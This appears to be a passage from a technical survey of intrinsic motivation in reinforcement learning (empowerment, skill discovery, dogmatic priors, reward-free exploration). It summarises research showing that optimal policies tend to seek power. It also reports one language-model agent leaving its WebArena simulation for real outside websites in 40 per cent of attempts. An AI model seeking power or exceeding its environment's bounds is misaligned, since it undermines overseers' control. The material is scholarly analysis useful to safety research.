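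Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi that moved at random 20 per cent of the time on a 5-by-5 grid. Empowerment was generally higher at the centre than in the corners, but it also rose where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was in the car, at the destination. In those places, the pick-up and drop-off actions have an effect that they lack elsewhere.

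For two decades, the link between empowerment and central positions had been observed but not proved. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove a version of it in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, but for a different kind of centre. They represent each way of behaving by the distribution of future states it produces, and measure how far these distributions lie from their average. Empowerment is then the radius of the region the agent can reach. In the last row of the table for the lopsided switch, for example, both actions were 0.322 bits from the average. A state with high empowerment is the centre of a large region in this sense, but it can still be far from most of the map.

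### Continuous worlds

Counting outcomes fails when positions and speeds are real numbers. If nothing is random, any two different pushes leave a pendulum at slightly different angles, so every state gets the highest possible score. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little noise to represent the limited precision of sensors and motors. Two pushes then count as different only to the extent that their results can be told apart despite the noise.

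The agent learns how the world works from its own experience. It uses Gaussian process regression, a statistical method, to predict the next state for each action and the uncertainty of that prediction, and it chains these predictions over three or five steps. It then randomly samples the possible results and runs the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on the samples. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of action sequences.

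The designer has to decide how much noise to add. *C-STEP* (2026) argues that this choice doesn't affect which states come out on top. When the noise has the same size everywhere, it lowers every score by the same amount,

$$\ln\left(\epsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is its standard deviation. The argument treats the spread of the outcomes as if the noise added nothing to it, so it holds only when the noise is small by comparison. With a lot of noise, many fine differences between outcomes can become worth less than one large difference.

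A faster method approximates the effects of small control changes as linear. The channel then splits into separate directions, some easier to influence than others. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) divides a fixed amount of control power among these directions using a standard procedure called water-filling. Water-filling gives the most power to the directions that are easiest to influence and none to those where noise would hide the effect.

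### Guessing the action from its result

For camera images even these methods are too slow. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network, the decoder, to guess which actions the agent had taken from the state they led to. If $q(a \mid s)$ is the probability the decoder gives to the true actions, then

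$$I(A;S) \ge H(A) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(a \mid s)\right]$$

The right-hand side can't exceed the mutual information, because a wrong decoder only loses information. The shortfall is the average divergence between the correct guess and the decoder's. Improving the decoder raises the estimate towards the mutual information, and improving the choice of actions raises the mutual information towards empowerment. Such estimates are called variational.

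In the hall, four equally likely button presses have an entropy of 2 bits. An untrained decoder that gives every button a probability of 1/4 yields an estimate of 0 bits. One that gives the right button a probability of 70 per cent yields about 1.49 bits, and a perfect one yields 2. In the static room no decoder can beat chance, so the best estimate is 0. Pathak's inverse model also guesses actions from observations, but its guesses served only to choose features for a reward based on surprise, while here the reward comes directly from the decoder's guess.

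### From actions to skills

Guessing a long sequence of actions is hard, and often pointless if many sequences end in the same place. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) replaced sequences with skills, which are whole ways of behaving that can respond to what the agent sees. As *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) sets it out, the training works like this:

1. The program draws a skill label $z$ at random.
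2. The agent acts until the skill ends, using a policy that takes $z$ as an extra input.
3. A network called the discriminator learns to guess $z$ from the first and last states.
4. The agent receives the reward $\log q(z \mid s_0, s_f) - \log p(z \mid s_0)$, where $s_0$ and $s_f$ are those two states.
5. Skills that earn more reward become more likely, and the next episode begins where this one ended.

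Four skills in the hall that each light a different lamp would earn 2 bits each. With eight skills, at least two would have to light the same lamp, and the average reward still could not exceed 2 bits. The reward therefore favours skills with different results over a larger number of skills.

The method also discourages exploration in practice. When a skill leads to a state the agent has never seen, the discriminator has not yet learned to link that state to the skill, so it predicts the skill poorly and the reward is low. *Variational Intrinsic Control* offered a second version that treats the actions themselves as the skills and is easier to train. But *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) showed that randomness in the environment biases this version's reward, so the agent reaches less than full empowerment unless it also models that randomness.

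Later methods kept all skills equally likely instead of adjusting their frequencies, and *Intrinsically motivated option learning* reports relative success with this on difficult control tasks. The best-known work of this kind is *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), in which simulated robots learned to walk and jump when rewarded only for making their skills distinguishable from one another. One of these skills solved the task in several standard tests, although the agent had never received the task's reward.

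Skill discovery grew out of empowerment but optimises a different quantity. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji et al.) compares two hikers. One climbs to a peak and stays there because many trails lead down from it, while the other walks down the trails. The first maximises potential empowerment, which is Klyubin's measure. The second, like skill discovery, maximises effective empowerment, which is the information that a given set of skills actually transmits to future states. A skill-learning agent in the cupboard would try and fail to make its skills distinguishable there, and this reward would give it no incentive to begin its next attempt in the hall.

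*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. One policy learns skills. A discriminator tries to identify which skill the agent used from a given starting state, and how well it does so gives a lower bound on that state's empowerment. A second policy takes this bound as its reward and learns to reach states where it is high. In each episode the second policy runs first, and the agent then tries a random skill from the state it has reached. An agent trained this way learned to build houses in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Because the scores are lower bounds, a state can score low only because the agent has not yet learned what it could do there, which is the same problem as with the lever.

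### Language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, used empowerment to evaluate agents rather than to motivate them. Their agents are programs in which a language model reads a description of the situation and chooses an action, such as clicking a link. Testing such agents usually requires a long list of tasks with known solutions. Song and colleagues hoped that a measure of influence could partly replace these tests without needing such a list.

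EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between an action and the state a random number of steps later, given the present state and averaged over the states the agent visits. Text makes this difficult because different wordings, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", can describe the same state. EELMA therefore first turns each text into a list of numbers that is similar for similar meanings. It then trains two networks together. One encodes the present observation, with or without the action, and the other encodes a future observation. Comparing the two codes gives a score for how well that future fits that present. Subtracting the score without the action from the score with it gives an estimate of what the action contributed.

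In two text games where empowerment could also be computed directly, the estimates ranked situations in nearly the same order as the direct calculation, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Agents that could not reason in writing before acting had much lower empowerment and earned less reward. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, removing this reasoning lowered empowerment from 0.29 to 0.09 bits.

Results in more realistic settings were mixed. Song and colleagues ran four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Empowerment closely tracked reward on three sites but not on the shopping site, where they suspect the main obstacle was reasoning about prices. Across all the sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was only 0.39, but measures of how much the agents' behaviour varied had even lower correlations, at 0.16 or below. In a simulation of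 airline customer service, larger models had more empowerment and more reward. In a retail version the order reversed, because the smaller models invented invalid commands and received a different error message for each.

One model had fairly high empowerment on the discussion site although it did poorly on the tasks. In 40 per cent of its attempts, it left the simulation for outside websites such as the real Reddit. This counted as influence under the formula but didn't help with the tasks.

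The measure also picked out moments when an agent gained access to something. In one test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage a shop. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones, even though nobody had told the program that logging in was important. True mutual information is never negative, but this estimate can be.

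Song and colleagues call the metric goal-agnostic because the estimator uses no information about tasks or rewards. But an agent that always takes the same action in the same state has zero effective empowerment, however many options it has. In these experiments, the prompts gave the agents different goals to make their behaviour vary. Other goals would have produced different behaviour, and might have led to a different empowerment estimate for the same model.

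## What the designer still has to choose

Novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress and empowerment all have formulas that name no goal and apply to any agent one can describe with probabilities. A designer who uses one of them may still have a large say in what the agent seeks. The argument for this, which we can call the substitution argument, runs as follows:

1. None of the formulas yields a number until someone fixes the agent's sensors, its actions, its horizon (how many steps ahead it looks) and its prior or learning algorithm.
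2. Fixing these differently changes which situations the agent prefers.
3. The formula gives no reason to fix them one way rather than another.
4. So the designer has moved the specification of what the agent seeks, not removed it.

Orseau wrote that the goal of his knowledge-seeking agent is not to "maximize arbitrary rewards". If the argument is sound, the choice of the agent's prior and horizon is still equally arbitrary.

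### Choosing the formula

The designer first has to choose the formula. The table ranks the four rooms under each objective. In every row except the last, the agent has not yet pulled the lever. A 1 marks the most attractive room, and an equals sign marks a tie.

| Objective | Cupboard | Static room | Lever room | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 3= | 1 | 2 | 3= |
| Visit counts | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
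| Entropy of what the agent sees | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Surprise, minimised | 1= | 4 | 3 | 1= |
| Information gain | 2= | 2= | 1 | 2= |
| Compression progress, ideal learner | 2= | 2= | 1 | 2= |
| Empowerment over one step, rule unknown | 2= | 2= | 2= | 1 |
| Empowerment over one step, rule known | 3= | 3= | 2 | 1 |

Every room comes first or ties for first in at least one row. An engineer could send the agent to the static room, the lever room or the hall just by choosing a formula. To send it to the cupboard, the engineer would also have to break a tie with the hall.

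Perhaps a theory of how agents form beliefs and act could single out one objective. Active inference, the theory of behaviour that Friston built on the free-energy principle, seemed to do this. It treats perception and action as one process of minimisation, and its literature suggests that only one quantity, expected free energy, can score the agent's future actions. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl and colleagues took the theory apart and found that other motives fit just as well. An agent in their framework works in three steps:

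1. For every sequence of actions it could take, it uses its past experience to compute the probabilities of future sensor readings, of the hidden states of its environment and of the unknown parameters that govern them.
2. A motivation function turns these probabilities into a score for each sequence.
3. The agent takes the first action of the sequence with the highest score, or chooses at random in a way that favours high scores.

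The motive enters only in the second step. Biehl and colleagues wrote out four functions that can serve as the motive: expected free energy, the information gain of knowledge-seeking agents, empowerment, and predictive information, which is the mutual information between the next few sensor readings and the few after those. Their work is mathematical, and they left comparisons of the resulting agents' behavior to later studies.

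Of the four rooms, the lever room scores highest on both information gain and predictive information, because the first lamp reading reveals the rule and so determines the second. The hall scores highest on empowerment, although the agent's beliefs are the same in each case.

With expected free energy, the designer must also choose whether the model treats the static room's random pixels as part of the hidden state or as noise in the camera. Without any goals added by the designer, expected free energy is the information gain minus the uncertainty about the readings that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. It also ranks the lever room first. The static room scores 0 if the pixels are part of the hidden state and −20 bits if they are noise, even though the agent would see the same pictures in both cases.

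### What each formula needs

The formulas are incomplete, which is the easiest part of the argument to check. Counting visits requires a rule for when two situations are the same. Surprise requires a model, and information gain requires a list of hypotheses with a prior. Learning progress requires a learner and a period over which to compare its errors.

Empowerment seems to require fewer choices from the designer. Klyubin and colleagues say they base it solely on the agent's sensors and actuators. This is nearly true in a grid world, where the only other thing the designer must choose is the horizon.

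In a continuous world, the designer also has to limit how finely the agent can tell results apart. One way is to round the readings, but rounding can make the agent prefer one position to another that is no different. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 the agent can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it seems to have two options. From 1.0 it can reach only 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it seems to have one. The agent therefore prefers 1.5 to 1.0, even though the line is the same everywhere.

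The other way is to assume some noise and a limit on the agent's effort. For movement in one direction, empowerment is then

$$\mathfrak{E} = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{g^2 P}{N}\right)$$

where $P$ is the limit on the average squared effort, $N$ is the variance of the noise and $g$ is how far one unit of effort moves the reading.

Suppose a robot can stand on a rail, where it moves in one direction with $g = 4$, or on a mat, where it moves in two directions with $g = 1$ in each and divides its effort evenly between them. If $P/N$ is 10, the rail is worth 3.67 bits and the mat 2.58. If $P/N$ is 100, the rail is worth 5.32 bits and the mat 5.67, so the robot prefers the mat. An engineer can measure a real robot's noise, but as Salge and colleagues note, a deterministic simulation has no natural noise level, so the designer has to make one up. They also admit that they limit the average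 square of the effort only because this makes the problem tractable, and that other limits would probably suit real motors better.

### The box

Klyubin and colleagues showed how much the sensors matter in an experiment with a box. They put an agent with the same moves as in their maze on an endless open grid, where its empowerment over five steps was 5.93 bits everywhere. They then added a box, either fixed or pushable, which the agent either could or could not perceive.

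| | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent senses only its own position | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Agent also senses the box's position | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |

A fixed box blocks some of the agent's paths, so an agent standing next to it can reach up to three fewer cells. Sensing the box makes no difference because its position never changes. A pushable box doesn't block the agent, so being near it makes no difference to an agent that can't sense it, but an agent that can sense it may be able to bring about as many as 221 combinations of its own position and the box's.

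The results in each row support Klyubin and colleagues' view of empowerment. With the same sensor in both columns, the agent that senses the box avoids it if it is fixed and seeks it if it is pushable, without being given a rule about boxes. The pushable column supports the substitution argument. Both agents have the same world and actions, but the one that senses the box heads for it, while the other has no reason to go anywhere.

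Salge and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants an agent to focus on changing its location could compute its empowerment from a location sensor alone. This would steer the agent fairly loosely, without a reward.

### How far ahead to look

The horizon also matters. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment in their 100-cell maze for four horizons. The last row of the table follows from an argument by Salge and colleagues.

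| Horizon | Lowest empowerment | Highest empowerment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 bits | 2.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
| 2 steps | 1.58 bits | 3.70 bits | 2.12 bits |
| 5 steps | 3.46 bits | 5.52 bits | 2.06 bits |
| 10 steps | 4.50 bits | 6.41 bits | 1.91 bits |
| 100 steps | 6.64 bits | 6.64 bits | 0 bits |

In a connected maze with 100 cells, any two cells are at most 99 moves apart. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead can therefore reach every cell from wherever it stands, so its empowerment is always $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits. This is the most the maze allows, and because it is the same in every cell, the agent has no reason to prefer one cell over another.

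The differences in empowerment between the four rooms also disappear if the agent can use the doors, knows the lever's rule, and looks far enough ahead to walk to any room and act there. It can then bring about eight outcomes that it can tell apart: the blank view, a picture in the static room, the lever room's lamp on or off, and any of the four lamps in the hall. The million pictures count as one outcome because the agent can't choose among them. Its empowerment is therefore 3 bits in every room, and it no longer favours the hall.

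At intermediate horizons, a change in horizon can reverse how an agent ranks two places. For example, an agent might have to choose between the middle of a long corridor and the centre of a sealed 3-by-3-cell room. If its horizon is one step, it chooses the room, because it can reach five cells there and only three in the corridor. It chooses the corridor if its horizon is five steps, because it can then reach eleven cells there and the room has only nine.

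Better sensors can also make empowerment the same everywhere. If the agent could sense every action it had ever taken, each of its 3,125 five-step sequences would lead to a different reading, and it would have 11.6 bits of empowerment even in a dead end. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Agents that know everything and can do anything find no structure in the world worth caring about, so they have to act through avatars with limited knowledge and power, as the gods did at Troy. An agent motivated by empowerment therefore needs limits to have any preferences, and Salge and colleagues treat the choice of those limits as a research question.

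### Coordinates

Some objectives also depend on the scale the designer uses to record a reading. Suppose a designer rewards a robot on a track for spreading its visits as evenly as possible across its sensor's readings, and the sensor reports the robot's position $x$, from 0 to 1. The robot will spend half its time in the left half of the track. If the designer then switches to a sensor that reports $x^2$, the left half of the track gives only readings below 1/4. To cover the new scale evenly, the robot has to cut its time in the left half from a half to a quarter.

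This happens because the entropy of a continuous variable changes when someone stretches the scale. If $Y = g(X)$ is an invertible relabelling, then

$$h(Y) = h(X) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 |g'(X)|\right]$$

where $h$ is the continuous version of entropy, which can be negative. The robot's old routine scores 0 bits on the $x$ scale, the most possible on that interval, but −0.44 bits on the $x^2$ scale.

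Mutual information doesn't depend on the sensor's scale, because stretching the scale changes both entropies in $h(S) - h(S \mid A)$ by the same amount, and the changes cancel. Information gain and empowerment are both forms of mutual information, so they keep their values under any invertible relabelling of the sensor. This is an advantage over objectives that reward even coverage.

The advantage disappears if the designer adds the same amount of noise to whichever scale the program uses. Suppose the robot can move up to 0.1 in either direction. On the $x$ scale, its range is 0.2 whether it starts at 0.1 or 0.9. On the $x^2$ scale, its range is 0.04 from the first position and 0.36 from the second. With a small, fixed amount of noise on the $x^2$ scale, the robot can distinguish about nine times as many outcomes from the second position as from the first, so its empowerment is about 3.2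 bits higher there.

### Bad priors

Aslanides and colleagues call the choice of prior a central issue for agents that learn by Bayes' rule. Even the universal prior requires a choice, because its weights depend on program lengths, which depend on the programming language, or more formally on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs.

For pure prediction this hardly matters, because a change of language changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that it can matter a great deal for AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent. They constructed what they call a dogmatic prior, which can make the agent follow almost any fixed way of behaving. It works like this:

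1. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always press the first button".
2. Imagine a world $\nu$ that looks normal while the agent follows $\pi$, but pays no reward ever again once the agent departs from it.
3. Mix this world with the usual average over all environments, $\xi$, to get a new forecast, $\xi' = \frac{1}{2}\nu + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. This is also a universal prior, because it still gives every computable environment some weight.

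While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights, and the threat keeps $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the agent's belief. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, any departure from $\pi$ is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ per step. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

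Suppose the agent in the hall gets 1 point per step when the third lamp is lit and 0.3 when the first is lit. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an agent that has learned the first lamp's reward expects about 0.3 per step from pressing the first button and at most 0.09 from anything else, so it will never learn the third lamp's reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, adapts the proof to lists of hypotheses that don't include the agent's own average forecast.

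Nobody has found a satisfactory test for excluding such priors as unnatural. Leike and Hutter mention an attempt to define natural machines by how easily they can simulate one another, which failed because the equations had no solution. Requiring a short translation from some standard machine still leaves the designer to choose the standard. The dogmatic machine also meets that requirement in one direction, since with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it needs at most 4 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

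Leike and Hutter's remedy for a bad prior is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. Another remedy adds a knowledge-seeking component to AIXI. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that pure knowledge-seekers explore well and learn their environments perfectly in the limit, whereas AIXI explores too little to overcome its prior's bias.

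The dogmatic prior shows why. Under this prior, a reward-seeker expects to lose all future reward if it disobeys. The equivalent for a knowledge-seeker is never being able to learn anything again. But disobeying would also tell the agent whether the threat is real. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent is about 91 per cent sure that it is, and testing it yields about 0.44 bits. If the prior has finite entropy, the information available from obeying must eventually run out, and the agent will then disobey.

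The prior can still postpone this for a very long time. If the agent assigns the threat a probability of 0.999999, testing it yields only about 0.00002 bits of information, and the agent will keep to the policy as long as doing so teaches it more than that. Orseau and colleagues proved a guarantee about what the agent eventually learns to predict, not about what it does before then, and an agent with a short life may never reach that point.

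Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the indifference prior, carries over more directly to knowledge-seekers. It uses a language in which the first part of every program scrambles the agent's first $m$ actions. Every scrambling is equally likely, so all actions have the same expected results, and a reward-seeker that lives for $m$ steps has no preference among them. The same symmetry makes all actions equally informative, so a knowledge-seeker would have no preference either. Leike and Hutter call this language unnatural because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. The result also fails if the agent lives longer than $m$ steps.

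### Letting the objective choose

The third premise would be false if an objective could determine its own sensors, horizon and prior. Salge and colleagues describe an experiment in which Klyubin's group partly achieved this. The group placed an agent on a grid where the concentration of a chemical fell with distance from the centre. Each of the agent's sensors measured the concentration at one position relative to the agent, and the agent learned only which sensor had the highest reading. A genetic algorithm arranged the sensors to maximise the agent's empowerment over four steps.

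An agent that started some way from the centre evolved a cluster of sensors around the centre's location, and one that started much farther away evolved sensors that showed only the centre's direction. So empowerment can give some indication of which sensors are worth having. But the researchers still chose the horizon and the starting position, and they had to add a small penalty for each sensor to prevent degenerate designs. When they evolved the agent's actuators instead, many different designs did equally well.

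Without such restrictions, agents pursuing these objectives tend to choose badly. Adding sensors never lowers empowerment, so an agent that could add them freely would eventually record its own actions and lose all its preferences. An agent that sought information and could choose its prior would choose ignorance, because that leaves it the most to learn. An agent rewarded for compression progress would choose to update its model less often, since a slow learner can get more reward for the same discovery. The third premise is therefore slightly too strong, since the objectives do give some guidance, but a designer would have to overrule most of it.

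### What the designer can't choose

The first two premises are well supported, but they don't show that a designer can make the agent seek whatever the designer wants. If the designer hides the hall's lamps from an agent that knows how the lever works, the hall's one-step empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0, and the lever room becomes the best place, with 1 bit. If the designer instead shows the agent only one of the hall's lamps, both rooms have 1 bit.

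No such change can put the cupboard first. If $R$ is the state of the room after the agent acts, and the sensor observes only the room, then

$$I(A;S) \le I(A;R)$$

because a sensor can't report more about the agent's actions than the room contains. In the cupboard there is only one possible outcome, so the right-hand side is zero for every sensor. It is also zero in the static room, where the pixels don't depend on what the agent does. Choosing the sensors therefore lets the designer decide between the hall and the lever room, while the formula rules out the other two.

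The designer could get around this, but only in limited or contrived ways. A sensor that recorded the agent's own actions would give the cupboard some empowerment, but it would do the same for every room, so the cupboard could at most match the others. To give the cupboard more empowerment than the other rooms, the designer would have to fit a recorder that worked only there, which is as deliberate as adding a reward. The designer could also give the agent a false model in which the cupboard responds to its actions.

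A designer who rewards information gain can send the agent to a cupboard but can't easily keep it there. If the agent starts out considering every probability that the view there will change equally likely, it expects to gain about 0.28 bits from its first look. After ten looks with no change, it expects to gain only about 0.05 bits from another.

Empowerment also rewards control over a thing rather than any particular state of it. An engineer who wants the third lamp to stay lit could give the agent a sensor that detects only that lamp. The agent would then value being able to turn the lamp on and off, but would have no reason to leave it on. To change that, the engineer would have to arrange the world so that the agent could do more while the lamp was lit. Minimising surprise with a fixed prior is different because the prior can encode any reward. The substitution argument is therefore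 strongest against that objective and weaker against empowerment.

An intrinsic objective does more than move the specification, because it removes the need to choose a reward function. It leaves the designer's other choices in place, but a designer who supplies a reward also has to choose sensors, actions, a horizon and usually a prior. In Aslanides's experiments, for example, a reward-seeking agent that modelled each tile of a maze separately kept exploring after it had found the only dispenser, and it collected less reward than an agent with a more informed model.

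But the designer's other choices become more important, because they can change what the agent tries to do. If an agent gets a point whenever the third lamp is lit, a new sensor may help it light the lamp sooner, but lighting the lamp remains its goal. For the agent on the grid, a new sensor created the goal of going to the box.

### What a body supplies

Defenders of empowerment answer much of this by saying that an agent's body already determines its sensors and actions. Salge and colleagues say that, apart from a few minor parameters, an agent's embodiment in the world determines its empowerment. An engineer who includes all of a robot's cameras and motors in the formula hasn't selected any of them for the sake of the motive. On this view, the agent that can sense the box and the one that can't are different agents, so we should expect them to seek different things.

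The reply works for sensors and actions as long as the designer uses everything the body provides, but in most of the published experiments the designer didn't. The sensors in the maze and on the grid gave the agent's exact position, and in one case the box's, which no eye or ear could do. The researchers chose these readings because they suited the demonstration.

The designer also has to choose how far ahead the agent looks, because its body doesn't determine this. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. In the maze, cells with high empowerment tended to be close to all the others whether the agent looked five or ten steps ahead. But at 100 steps, the agent had no preferences left.

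Robots' bodies also reflect what their makers wanted them to do. A robot vacuum cleaner has a dirt sensor because someone wanted clean floors. Suppose a vacuum cleaner that maximizes empowerment senses only whether the floor beneath it is dirty, and looks one step ahead without moving. On a dirty patch it can clean or wait, so its empowerment is 1 bit. On a clean patch it can't change what it senses, so its empowerment is 0 bits. The sensor makes the robot's empowerment depend on dirt, as its maker might have hoped, but the robot keeps more empowerment by leaving the dirt than by removing it. The reply is more promising for animals than for robots because no maker designed animals' bodies for a purpose.

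## Are these drives justified because they help with any later task?

An objective that depends on a designer's choices can still be justified. The usual justification for these drives is that they prepare an agent for goals it hasn't been given yet. Salge and colleagues used their corkscrew example to make this case for empowerment. Much the same argument applies to curiosity, since an agent that has explored its surroundings should do better at whatever task comes next.

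If a drive is justified because it helps with any later task, then it is a means to other ends, at least from the designer's point of view. This justification answers the objection that the choice of drive is arbitrary only if the drive helps whatever the later task is. If it prepares an agent for some tasks better than others, a designer who chooses the drive is also partly choosing the tasks.

### Collecting data for any reward

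Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a strong version of the claim. Their agent first explores for a number of episodes, each $H$ steps long, and receives no reward. It then has to stop acting. Someone gives it a reward function, perhaps the most awkward one they can think of, and the agent must use its records to find a policy whose expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The method works like this:

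1. For each state and each step of the episode, the agent invents a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and learns ways of acting that earn it.
2. It runs many more episodes, picking one of these ways of acting at random each time, and records every transition.
3. It uses the records to estimate how often each action leads from one state to another.
4. When a reward function arrives, it computes a near-optimal policy for the estimated world.

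The agent can ignore states that are very hard to reach. If every policy reaches a state with probability less than $\epsilon/(2SH^2)$, where $S$ is the number of states, that state can add almost nothing to the expected reward under any reward function.

With $A$ actions, and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the number of episodes the agent needs is at most of the order of

$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

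apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as $\epsilon$ shrinks. After that, with high probability, the same data will do for any number of reward functions.

Learning to earn a single known reward takes only about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Jin and colleagues proved that any reward-free method needs at least about $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes to prepare for every reward, roughly $S$ times as many. The agent needs the extra episodes because it must learn the probability of every result of each action, not just how good the results are on average.

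*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extended the approach to worlds too large for a table of states, provided that known features of each situation determine the rewards and transitions by a linear formula. Its agent explores by using the uncertainty in its own estimates as a reward. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) showed that in such worlds, the data an agent needs grows no faster with the number of features when it prepares for every reward than when it learns for one. But the designer has to supply the features, and the agent is prepared only for rewards that those features can express.

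These results support novelty better than they support the other drives, because the agent needs data from every state it can reach. Jin and colleagues also analysed a simple count-based bonus, which gives the agent 1 point in states it has visited too seldom and 0 elsewhere. An agent with this bonus also collects enough data for any reward, though it needs far more episodes. An agent that maximised the entropy of its visits would cover the states similarly.

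An agent rewarded for surprise would spend the exploration phase in the static room. An agent that maximised empowerment would spend it in the hall, and if its task turned out to be lighting the lamp in the lever room, it would have no record of which way to move the lever.

Even for novelty, "any reward" means any function of the states and actions the agent records. The four rooms have 1,048,583 states if every picture in the static room counts as a separate state. The designer can reduce this to eight by treating all the pictures as one state, which makes $S^2$ about 17 billion times smaller. But the agent then can't prepare for a task such as leaving the static room whenever the first pixel is black, because its records don't include the pixel.

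### Being in the right place

Jin's agent starts every episode afresh, so it doesn't matter where it has ended up when the task arrives. For an agent with only one life, it does. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure how well placed an agent is by averaging over many possible reward functions. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the most discounted reward an agent can expect to earn from state $s$ if the reward function is $R$. The POWER of the state is

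$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

where $\mathcal D$ says how likely each reward function is. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

In a small graph, Turner and colleagues compare a dead end with a state from which the agent can stay put or move to one neighbour and stay there. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The dead end then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The state with two options has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With $k$ such options, POWER is $k/(k+1)$, so we can calculate it for the four rooms with the doors shut.

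| Room | Options the agent can choose between | Empowerment over one step | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| Static room | 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| Lever room, rule known | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 |
| Hall | 4 | 2 bits | 4/5 |

The agent can't choose the picture in the static room, so the room counts as one option, and its reward is the average for all the pictures. Both measures rank the rooms in the same order, which somewhat supports the idea that empowerment prepares an agent for unknown tasks.

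POWER assumes that the agent knows how its world works, so the lever room has a POWER of 2/3 even before the first pull. Turner and colleagues also define a version that counts only the policies the agent has found so far. Under that version, an agent that didn't know the lever's rule would score 1/2 on average and could raise its score by learning the rule.

Empowerment and POWER can disagree. Klyubin's empowerment depends only on what the agent senses at the end of a plan, but many tasks also reward states along the way. Turner and colleagues describe two places with equal empowerment at every horizon. In one, the agent can choose an intermediate state and a later state independently, while in the other the first choice restricts the second. The agent can do better at a task that rewards both states if it starts where the choices are independent, and POWER is higher there.

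An option with more POWER isn't always the better choice either. In another example, an agent can move to a place with access to three resting states, which has a POWER of 3/4, or to a place with access to only two of them, which has a POWER of 2/3. For two-thirds of the reward functions, the best resting state is one of those two, so going through the place with more POWER is a detour.

### Which tasks count?

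The even spread of rewards is a choice, and POWER depends on it. If $\mathcal D$ contains only one reward function, which gives 1 point per step in the cupboard, the cupboard's POWER is 1 and the hall's is 0. Turner and colleagues make the same point about the dead end in their graph, which has the highest possible POWER if the only task is to be there.

The theorem about POWER counts reward functions instead of assigning probabilities to them. It starts with any distribution over reward functions and considers every version made by swapping which states get which rewards. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the theorem, if one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has more POWER than the second in at least as many of these versions as it has less.

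Leaving aside the static room, suppose the task is to see one particular view. There are seven such tasks, one for the cupboard, two for the lever room and four for the hall. The hall has more POWER than the cupboard for the four hall tasks, less for the cupboard task, and the same for the two lever room tasks. The proof pairs each version of the task that favours the cupboard with one that favours the hall, by swapping the cupboard's reward with a lamp's.

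The share can be larger than a bare majority. In a small example, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the share of versions in which avoiding a dead end is optimal from at least half to at least three-quarters. The paper suggests that dying immediately would be optimal for Pac-Man under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

But counting reward functions doesn't show which ones people will use. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions may be much more likely than others, and that designers usually try to write a good one. For example, a robot might have to hold a door shut while someone repairs the lock, which leaves it able to do almost nothing else. Few of the possible reward functions favor this behavior, but the person repairing the lock needs the robot to have one that does.

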